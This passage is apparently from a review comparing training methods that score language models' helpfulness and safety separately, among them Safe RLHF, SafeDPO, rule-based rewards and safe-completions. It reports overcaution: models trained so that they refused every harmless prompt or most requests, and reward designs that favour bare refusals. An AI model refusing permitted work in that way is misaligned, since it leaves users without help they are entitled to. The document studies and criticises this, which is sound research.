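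Peng and colleagues describe the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified penalty alone, but they changed other settings too. For Llama, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's. RePO also scaled the reward term by 0.05 and the cost term by 1, and the listed Safe RLHF settings include no such scaling. For Alpaca, they used the Safe RLHF policy that the Peking University group had released, with that group's own settings. Some of RePO's advantage could therefore come from tuning.

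They also did not measure false refusals. GPT-4o's prompts covered hateful speech, malicious instructions, physical dangers and controversial topics, so a policy that refused nearly everything could have done well. The rise in reward is some evidence against blanket refusal, but it comes from the same reward model that guided training.

### Guarantees about averages and tails

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, kept the limit on average cost but added a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest. To be deliberately pessimistic, it applies the limit during training to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The trained policy then answers the prompts that were set aside, and the method calculates an upper confidence bound on the average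 cost of those answers. It returns the policy only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

This protects a developer from mistaking a lucky sample for a safe policy, but not from compensation, where low costs on harmless answers offset high costs on harmful ones. The costs in the nine-and-one example have a standard deviation of 2.7. With 4,000 test answers, the number Chittepu and colleagues set aside in one experiment, the 90 per cent upper bound on the average cost would be about −0.05. The policy in that example, which gives one harmful answer in ten, would therefore pass the final test with a limit of zero.

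The meaning of the limit is also uncertain. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on the safety rankings but leaves out the loss terms for safe-or-unsafe labels. Chittepu and colleagues say these terms artificially inflate the costs of harmful answers. Without them, a cost of zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. HC-RLHF can guarantee, with high probability, that its cost model's average score is below zero, but a score below zero needn't mean that an annotator would call the answer safe.

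In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, the most that the test allowed, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. But every policy passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects policies that break the limit. In a separate experiment with one run at each of five limits, Safe RLHF met the three looser limits but missed the two stricter ones, −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

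GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, with both policies based on Llama-3.2-3B. It judged HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and safer on 46 and less safe on 29. The helpfulness lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the safety lead is borderline statistically significant. The main results don't include a test on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

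A year later, part of the same group dropped the limit on average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of a policy's costs with that of the starting model. Its method, RAD, in effect sorts each model's answers from lowest to highest cost and compares them rank by rank. Ideally, the trained policy has the lower cost at every rank, including the worst. A developer can also weight the ranks, for instance by counting only the most harmful answers.

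The constraint is weaker than this ideal. It averages the improvements across all ranks, counting any rank that gets worse as zero, and requires the average to reach a minimum, which the experiments set at 10. Suppose all ten of the starting model's answers have a cost of 0, and the trained policy gives nine answers at −12 and one at 8. The average improvement is 10.8, so the policy meets the constraint even though its worst answer is more harmful than any of the starting model's. It would fail if the constraint counted only the worst tenth of answers, because the worst answer has not improved. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on no rank getting worse, and report that this typically becomes nearly true by the end of training.

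They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven ways of weighting the ranks, three times each, and compared the results with Safe RLHF. Four of the seven illustrate the pattern. The second column gives the share of answers that their cost model judged safe on the BeaverTails test prompts. The others show how often GPT-4o-mini found the RAD policy more or less safe than Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, with ties making up the rest:

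| RAD weighting | Judged safe | RAD safer | RAD less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ranks equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Only the worst answers | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| More weight on worse answers, power curve | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| More weight on worse answers, exponential curve | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93 per cent of the time, and comparing whole distributions did not raise that share until the weighting favoured the worst answers. Counting only the worst answers lowered helpfulness, as scored by the reward model, while weighting by a power or exponential curve kept it roughly level with Safe RLHF's.

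RAD's cost model, like HC-RLHF's, learned only from rankings and also supplied the training signal, so its "safe" ratings are doubtful for the same two reasons. The missing zero matters less for RAD's constraint, which compares two policies on one scale. HarmBench is a better test because it uses new prompts and an independent judge, and the improvements there were modest. However, HarmBench can't measure needless refusals because all its prompts are harmful.

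### Choosing the weight after training

A developer can even delay the choice until the policy is answering users. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, a method that doesn't change the language model's parameters. In its best-performing form, the model generates 20 answers to each prompt, and the system picks the one with the highest reward minus weighted cost. To set the weight on cost, the researchers generated 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration prompts and searched for the value that just satisfied a limit on average cost. The reward and cost models were trained on the two BeaverTails rankings.

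The calibration results for Llama-3.2-3B show how sensitive the weight is to the limit:

| Limit on average cost | Weight on cost | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | Impossible | – |

Tightening the limit from −4 to −4.5 multiplied the weight by almost 29. At a weight of 17, a very helpful answer would rank below a refusal that was only slightly safer. If the limit were tightened further, no weight could meet it, because the system can only choose among answers that the model already gives. All these choices used the same labels, scoring models and language model.

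The limits aren't comparable between models. The researchers used −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, because the starting models had different average costs. If zero marked the boundary between safe and harmful answers, a limit of 0.8 would allow a policy whose average answer was harmful. Here the limit may mean very little, because the cost models again learned from rankings without safety labels.

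For the final comparison, the researchers scored answers to 1,024 BeaverTails prompts with Beaver's unified reward and cost models. Different models had selected the answers, so the test is less circular than RePO's. But the scoring models were also trained on labels from Peking University's annotators, so any gaps in those labels affect the scores too. By these scores, Safe RLHF had the best tradeoff of all the methods, and LARA had the best among methods that leave the model's weights unchanged.

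GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its ratings barely changed when the weight in LARA went from 0 to 0.6 or 2. Across all the methods, its helpfulness and safety ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. The researchers conclude that GPT merges the two qualities and that the Beaver scores measure the tradeoff better.

They may be right, and if safety also affects GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness, some of the helpfulness wins it gave Safe RLHF in earlier experiments were partly wins for safety. But the Beaver models learned from people told to ignore one quality while judging the other, and those instructions would themselves help produce a low correlation. If only models trained on these labels can detect a change in the weight, ordinary users might not notice it either. Human judges would make the comparison more informative, as would harmless prompts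 that look dangerous, because the researchers didn't measure false refusals.

### Training without the safety ranking

All the methods so far depend on a cost model that learned from safety rankings. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use only the helpfulness ranking and the safe-or-unsafe labels, and they train no reward or cost model. Before training, they apply a simple rule to each preference pair:

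- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

In the example of the user who wants to steal groceries, the shoplifting plan is more helpful than the bare refusal, but it is unsafe, so the refusal becomes the preferred answer. The bare refusal and the reply suggesting a food bank are both safe, so the food-bank reply is preferred because it is more helpful. A pair of shoplifting plans would provide no training signal, since both are unsafe.

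The policy then learns directly from the altered pairs through direct preference optimisation. Let $\rho(y)$ be the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is to give answer y than the starting model was. The loss on each pair is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l) - m\Delta\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer after any swap, β controls how close the policy stays to the starting model, and m is 1 if the pair contains one safe and one unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. The safety margin, Δ, works like Llama 2's margin for strong preferences. *BSO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, calls the margin a heuristic that doesn't follow from the original objective. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the ideal policy, though it can affect the results of real training.

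That ideal policy never gives an unsafe answer, provided the starting model has some chance of answering each prompt safely. This is stricter than a limit on average cost, and it rules out compensation entirely. But it treats every label as correct, although annotators disagreed on almost one in five. If an annotator wrongly marks a useful answer unsafe, the swap ranks any safe refusal above it, however helpful the answer is.

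Kim and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs from the Peking University data and also tried models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They report much better safety with competitive helpfulness. According to Papernotes' *SafeDPO*, a third-party summary, 96.87 per cent of the policy's answers were harmless, and training was 25 times faster than with Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues also ran XSTest to check whether strict safety training had made the policy refuse harmless prompts. Theirs is the only one of the five projects to include false refusals in its main experiments.

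SafeDPO turns the separate judgements into a single order, so it comes close to training on a merged ranking. Kim and colleagues compared it with policies trained on the helpfulness ranking alone, on the safety ranking alone, and on only those pairs whose more helpful answer was safe. They did not train a policy on overall preferences with the same loss, which would have tested the effect of asking separate questions.

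### Which safety labels a developer needs

All these methods use the helpfulness ranking, but they differ in what they take from the safety annotation:

| Method | Safety ranking | Safe-or-unsafe labels | Starting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Yes | Yes | Alpaca-7B |
| RePO | Yes | Yes | Alpaca-7B, Llama-3.2-3B |
| HC-RLHF | Yes | No | Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B |
| RAD | Yes | No | Qwen2.5-3B |
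| LARA | Yes | No | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B |
| SafeDPO | No | Yes | Alpaca-7B and others |

The safe-or-unsafe labels seem harder to drop. Without them, a developer can train one policy to be safer than another but can't say where the boundary between safe and unsafe answers is.

The safety ranking adds limited information to the safety labels. The annotation guide required a safe answer to rank above an unsafe one, so for those pairs the ranking only repeats the labels. It adds information when both answers are safe or both are unsafe. For two safe answers, the helpfulness ranking often puts them in the same order, as it does for the food-bank reply and the bare refusal. For two unsafe answers, the safety ranking identifies the less harmful one, but a developer may not want the policy to learn either.

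*Certifiable Safe RLHF* goes further and argues that the safety ranking can overwhelm the safety labels. It claims that five answers have only five labels but form ten pairs, so the ranking can push a safe answer's cost above zero just because the other answers are even safer. This doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which adds two label terms for every pair. Five answers therefore contribute ten ranking terms and 20 label terms. A cost model could satisfy all of them by giving five safe answers costs from −1 to −5.

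The paper's examples of errors are more worrying. Safe RLHF's cost model marked as unsafe a reply that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith and a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". The researchers chose these examples to support their own cost model, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. But if Safe RLHF's cost model does react to alarming words, a policy trained against it may learn to avoid those words, and a test that uses the same model will count this as an improvement in safety.

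There is also evidence in favour of the ranking. In the Peking University group's own experiments, replacing the cost model with safety classifiers made Safe RLHF's policies considerably less safe. In LARA's comparison, Safe RLHF had a better tradeoff than SafeDPO according to both judges. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score that improves as an answer becomes slightly less harmful, and a ranking teaches the cost model these small differences better than a yes-or-no label does. SafeDPO compares finished answers and has no such score. But Safe RLHF also trains on new answers that the policy generates as it improves, while SafeDPO uses a fixed set, which could explain the result in LARA just as well.

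A direct test would be to train two cost models from the same base on the Peking University data, one with the full loss and one without the ranking term, and run Safe RLHF or RePO with each. If the resulting policies were equally safe and helpful, annotators could skip the safety ranking and use the time to label more answers. The annotators also agreed more often on the labels than on the ranking.

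## Separate helpfulness and safety scores from written rules and AI graders

A developer can also put the questions to a language model, called an AI grader, instead of a person. The developer describes a good answer in writing, and the grader judges each answer against that description. OpenAI has published two methods that judge safety against written rules and score helpfulness separately. Its research on the earlier method also shows how a gap in annotators' instructions led a model to refuse every harmless request in a test.

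### Rules added to a helpfulness score

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts with a reward model trained only on helpfulness rankings. None of the ranked conversations contained an unsafe request, so the annotators, unlike those following the BeaverTails guide, never had to credit a burglary plan for being thorough. When a prompt called for a refusal, this reward model scored good refusals, bad refusals and harmful answers about the same, so the safety signal had to come from another source.

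Under OpenAI's policy for the experiment, the model should respond to every request in one of three ways. It should give a hard refusal to requests for criminal advice, with a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. It should give a soft refusal to users who want to harm themselves, acknowledging their feelings but giving no methods. It should comply with all other requests, including harmless ones on sensitive subjects, such as a request for a historical summary of a crime.

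For each kind of response, the researchers wrote short statements that are either true or false of an answer, for instance that it contains an apology, criticises the user or complies with part of the request. In Sparrow, people had judged whether a reply broke a rule. Here a language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the training score for an answer y was:

$$R_{\text{total}}(y) = R_{\text{help}}(y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(y)$$

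$R_{\text{help}}$ is the helpfulness score, $\phi_i$ is the probability that statement $i$ is true of the answer, and $w_i$ is the weight on that statement. The score for each kind of response had 18 to 23 such terms, a few of which combined several statements into a grade such as "ideal".

To set the weights, the team had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one harmful answer. The team then fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, the better of any two answers would score at least one point higher in total.

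Suppose a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the helpfulness model scores a shoplifting plan 2 and a brief refusal 0.5. The refusal's score from the rules must then be at least 2.5 points higher than the plan's. Weights of −2 on "contains disallowed content" and 1 on "refuses" would be enough. If the grader gives these statements probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for the plan, the plan's total is 2 − 1.9 + 0.05 = 0.15. If it gives them 0.02 and 0.98 for the refusal, the refusal's total is 0.5 − 0.04 + 0.98 = 1.44.

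The weights stay fixed during training but depend on which response the prompt calls for. The score therefore depends heavily on how the developer classifies the prompt, as it does with Llama 2's tags. Mu and colleagues classified prompts automatically, and people agreed with 90 per cent of the labels that called for a hard refusal. For the other 10 per cent, training would have rewarded a hard refusal where people wanted a different response.

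### How human ratings taught a model to refuse everything

For comparison, the team asked annotators who knew the policy well to collect four answers to each safety prompt and rate them from 1 to 7. This is closer to an overall question than to separate ones, because one number covered both whether the model should refuse and how well it refused. If the prompt called for a refusal, a perfect refusal got 7, a wordy one got less, and an answer with disallowed content got 1.

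The first model trained on these ratings had a perfect safety score, but it refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the instructions for producing diverse answers, which didn't specify how often to include a refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their poor answers. The data had equal numbers of harmless prompts and prompts that called for a hard refusal, so it contained about three times as many examples of good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though the safety ratings made up only 1 per cent of its training data.

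Annotators can therefore judge every answer correctly and still produce an over-cautious model if they rarely see a needless refusal to mark down. Separate questions alone wouldn't prevent this, because helpfulness rankings discourage needless refusals only if they include some. To fix this, the team replaced one of the poor answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and retrained the model.

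Vague instructions also let annotators' own assumptions into the data. In one experiment, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries.

The table compares three large models, including one trained on the corrected human ratings. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The figures are percentages:

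| Training data and reward | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Helpfulness data and human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Helpfulness score and rule scores | 97.3 | 97.0 |

Mu and colleagues summarise each row with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of its two percentages. The model trained with rules scores 97.1, and the model trained on human ratings scores 91.7. But the model trained with no safety data scores 95.8, so F1 may not reflect what a developer wants. Compared with the human ratings, the rules lowered the false refusal rate by 12.3 points and raised the rate of disallowed content by 2.7 points. A developer who weighed a point of disallowed content more than about 4.5 times as heavily as a point of false refusals would prefer the model trained on human ratings.

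That developer could also increase the weights on the rules. Another run used large weights set by hand, and the resulting model was about as safe as the one trained on human ratings while refusing far fewer harmless prompts. The gap between the rules and the human ratings was smaller on the harmless prompts from XSTest, where the model trained with the rules answered 99.5 per cent and the model trained on human ratings answered 95.5 per cent.

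The most informative run, on medium-sized models, added the rule scores to the reward model trained on human ratings. The share of harmless prompts that the policy answered rose from 75.3 to 91.7 per cent, while the share of answers without disallowed content fell from 99.3 to 96.2. (The appendix table seems to have these two column headings swapped, since only this reading fits the text.) Adding the rule scores therefore changed the refusal rate a lot, even though the human labels were the same.

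Rules also need a capable grader. On 518 answers the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest grader judged the statements with 93.6 per cent accuracy and the smallest with 43.8 per cent. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless prompts.

### Helpfulness multiplied by safety

In August 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* described the method OpenAI had used for GPT-5. Its previous models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then to comply or refuse. The new method scores the answer instead. A safety score, s, is 1 if the answer complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 if it breaks the policy severely, and somewhere in between for milder violations. A helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn it directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. The training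 reward is the product:

$$r = h \times s$$

One of OpenAI's training examples concerns a user who asks whether they can pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. With invented scores, four possible answers would compare as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to avoid being stopped | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Describes roughly how shops catch thieves | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 1.3 |
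| Says only "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Declines, explains the consequences and suggests saving up | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

Adding and multiplying the scores both rank the constructive refusal first. With addition, a bare refusal would get 73 per cent of the best answer's reward, so a policy could score fairly well by refusing everything. With multiplication, a bare refusal gets only 20 per cent, so training favours useful answers more strongly.

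Multiplication also helps with borderline prompts, because the safety score can't exceed 1. Safe RLHF's rule can reward a refusal for being safer than an answer that is already safe. Under OpenAI's rule, if tips for stealing the show at a talent contest score 0.9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, they beat a refusal that scores 0.2 and 1. The refusal would win only if the grader gave the tips a safety score below about 0.22, perhaps because it misread "steal".

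The method's stated aim is to make the model as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy, but the formula doesn't quite do this. If the description of how shops catch thieves became more detailed and its helpfulness rose to 0.8 while its safety stayed at 0.7, its product of 0.56 would beat the constructive refusal. A mild violation can therefore increase the reward if it makes the answer sufficiently more helpful. A developer could prevent this by giving every violation a score of zero, but then training would not reward the model for making a violation less severe.

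### What changed under safe-completions

OpenAI tested the method on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. The versions were meant to differ only in their safety training. AI graders judged four answers from each version to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

The version trained with safe-completions was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Among answers the graders considered safe, its were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts they were more helpful by over one point on a scale from 1 to 4.

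The model could have made this large gain by refusing more constructively rather than less often, since the scale gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3. Users may well appreciate more constructive refusals, but those with harmless requests still don't get what they asked for. The small gain on benign prompts is better evidence about false refusals, though a refusal rate would be clearer.

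Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the graders. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour and rated 90 per cent of the new version's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. They also chose its answers more often as striking the better balance.

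The method also made the remaining failures less severe, and the share of answers that reviewers rated plainly unsafe fell by a third. However, the new version gave unsafe answers slightly more often on malicious prompts about illicit activity. OpenAI thinks these answers were probably less harmful. A reward in which helpfulness can outweigh mild violations could produce this pattern.

OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse. GPT-5's safety was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

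Even the controlled test can't show how much multiplying the scores contributed, because the new version had also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning. Those answers demonstrated partial help and constructive refusals. OpenAI didn't report results for a version that used the same examples and scores but added the scores instead.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that came only from a safety classifier. The model became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely large share of requests. The team then tried a hybrid reward that also penalised excessive refusals and included a general quality score. Safety still rose from about 60 to over 97 per cent, as judged by a different classifier, but without so many refusals. The same safety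 scorer can therefore lead to either result, depending on the rest of the reward. The team added the refusal penalty and the quality score together, so either might account for most of the drop in refusals.

OpenAI's approach is part of a wider trend. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give safe explanations and alternatives, and on judging answers by their content instead of by whether the model refuses.

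### What one AI-generated label leaves out

Developers can also ask AI graders several separate questions and then merge the results. *UltraFeedback* (2023) is a widely used preference dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four answers to each. GPT-4 scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers who download the popular "binarised" version see only which of two answers was preferred. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that the preferred answer is the one with the highest overall score, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three.

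*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, re-scored 500 of these pairs with existing reward models. Two general-purpose scores, from Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, matched the label on 73.0 and 74.6 per cent of pairs. ArmoRM's safety score, which was trained on BeaverTails, matched it on only 45.2 per cent. The study concludes that the labels are consistent with one particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety and don't measure quality in general.

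The safety result differs greatly from the results for the general scores, but it is weak on its own. The safety score matched the labels on 226 of the 500 pairs, while a score unrelated to the labels would match on about 250. The difference is just outside what chance would usually produce (p = 0.033). A developer therefore can't rely on these labels to favour the safer answer, but the result doesn't show that they strongly favour the more dangerous one.

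The low agreement seems more likely to come from the safety score tracking something else, such as a cautious tone, than from real conflicts between helpfulness and safety. The prompts are mostly ordinary questions and instructions, and two harmless answers give little basis for a safety comparison. Suppose one pair in ten had a real difference in safety and the score matched the label half the time on the rest. For total agreement to fall to 45.2 per cent, the label would have to favour the less safe answer in 98 per cent of the pairs that differed, or in 74 per cent if one pair in five differed. A useful follow-up would have people find the pairs with an unsafe answer and check which answer the label favours in those.

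None of GPT-4's four criteria was safety, so the label also contained no safety judgement. Merging the criteria made the data less informative, but even with separate scores a developer couldn't have told which answer was more dangerous. UltraRM shows the practical consequence, as it tended to favour answering even RewardBench's unsafe prompts. Its developers trained it on UltraFeedback and several other datasets, and took only the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's data.

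Something similar may have happened to Olmo 3, an open language model. *Where do LLM values come from*, a post from July 2026, reports that training on example answers made the 7-billion-parameter version safer and that preference training then made it less safe. The post reports only the overall effect of each training stage, so its results don't show whether a missing safety question caused the drop in safety.

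Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the effect of training one reward model on both criteria. They trained 54 small models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its red-team comparisons or both. Models trained only on the red-team data preferred the useful answer on 5.8 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, so a separate safety scorer trained this way would need a strong helpfulness score to offset its bias against useful answers.

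The models trained on both kinds of data often did worse than the specialists. On comparisons that at least one specialist had got right, Tanwar and Atanasova found that the mixed models averaged 57 per cent on helpfulness tasks and 62 per cent on safety tasks. This sets a very high standard, because the mixed model has to pick one answer each time, while only one of the specialists has to be right. If one specialist always refuses and another always answers, one of them will be right about each borderline prompt, even though neither can tell which prompts are harmless. The models were also small versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and Anthropic had found in 2022 that mixing the two kinds of data reduces accuracy much less in larger models.

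### Choosing safety rules for each pair

A developer with a long list of rules has to decide which ones matter for a given answer. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) began with 100 safety rules and trained a small model to choose five for each pair of answers. The training favored rules on which the two answers differ most, with a bonus for rules relevant to the prompt. If both answers respect privacy equally well but only one encourages theft, the rule about theft is more useful for choosing between them. A larger language model then rated both answers on the five rules, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one.

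The team labelled 1,000 pairs this way and used them to train an existing reward model further. Its score on RewardBench's safety section rose from 92.7 to 95.1 per cent. Using all 100 rules gave 93.9 per cent, and choosing five at random for each pair gave 93.3.

The total doesn't show that the model shifted towards caution. It got about 26 more right than before among the 490 pairs where it should prefer a refusal, but eight fewer among the 250 where it should prefer a useful answer, so its accuracy on those fell from 96.4 to 93.2 per cent.

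Li and colleagues saw the same shift when they relabelled samples of Anthropic's human preference data. The table shows the accuracy of reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, in per cent:

| Labels | All safety pairs | Requests models shouldn't answer | Harmless prompts with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annotators | 91.2 | 72.8 | 94.0 |
| Five chosen rules | 93.7 | 90.1 | 89.6 |

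Li and colleagues present this as evidence that their method can improve on human labels. It did for requests that call for a refusal, but it made the models worse at recognising harmless requests. This is unsurprising, because all 100 rules are about safety and none directly addresses whether the user got what they needed. The selection method could make the problem worse, because when two answers to a harmless prompt are almost equally safe, it picks the rules on which they differ most, and a small difference in caution may then decide the label.

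### Two measures in developers' documentation

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting harmful answers and needless refusals separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra did better on both than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI also found it less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgemental caveats. The test prompts came from difficult cases that earlier models had handled poorly, so the error rates don't describe everyday use.

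OpenAI seems to have kept its general approach since GPT-5. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2's safety measures as largely the same, and the card for GPT-6 Astra still uses the term "safe completions". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added training to make the model refuse more readily when OpenAI has flagged the user as potentially high-risk, so the balance between helpfulness and safety can depend on the user.

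The two measures don't always improve together. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. An overall preference score might have shown no change.

These tests evaluate finished models, so they don't show whether either company trained on two separate scores. They do show that both companies now measure false refusals and treat them as failures.

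### What carries over to human annotators

The most useful lesson for human annotation is that a developer can include at least one needless refusal among the answers compared for each harmless prompt, so that annotators can mark it down. This takes little effort and works with either one overall question or separate questions about helpfulness and safety.

OpenAI's scores also separate the two questions more cleanly. The BeaverTails guide rewards advice and alternatives in the safety ranking, whereas OpenAI counts them as helpfulness, so its safety score measures only whether the answer breaks the policy. Human annotators could separate the questions this way too, although nobody seems to have tested whether it would help them agree.

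The comparison between rules and human ratings doesn't show that people are worse judges than AI graders. Mu and colleagues gave the grader about 20 narrow questions but gave their annotators a single scale. The grader could also score every new answer during reinforcement learning, while the human ratings first had to be used to train a reward model, and the missing refusals caused problems at that step. A fairer test would ask people and an AI grader the same narrow questions, then train a reward model on each set of replies.

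Asking an AI grader two questions also doesn't guarantee two independent judgements, as GPT-4o-mini's overlapping ratings in the LARA experiments suggest. Human annotators who struggle to keep the questions apart can tell the researchers that the instructions need work, but an AI grader will return a number even if it fails to distinguish the questions.

An AI grader's consistency can also hide its mistakes. If one annotator in ten wrongly treats a political question as dangerous, the disagreement with the other nine will show up in the data. A single grader with the same bias would apply it to every answer, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* that annotators' backgrounds affect their safety labels and that what a model should do often has no clear right answer. On such questions, a written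 rule gives the grader a single answer, chosen by whoever wrote the rule.
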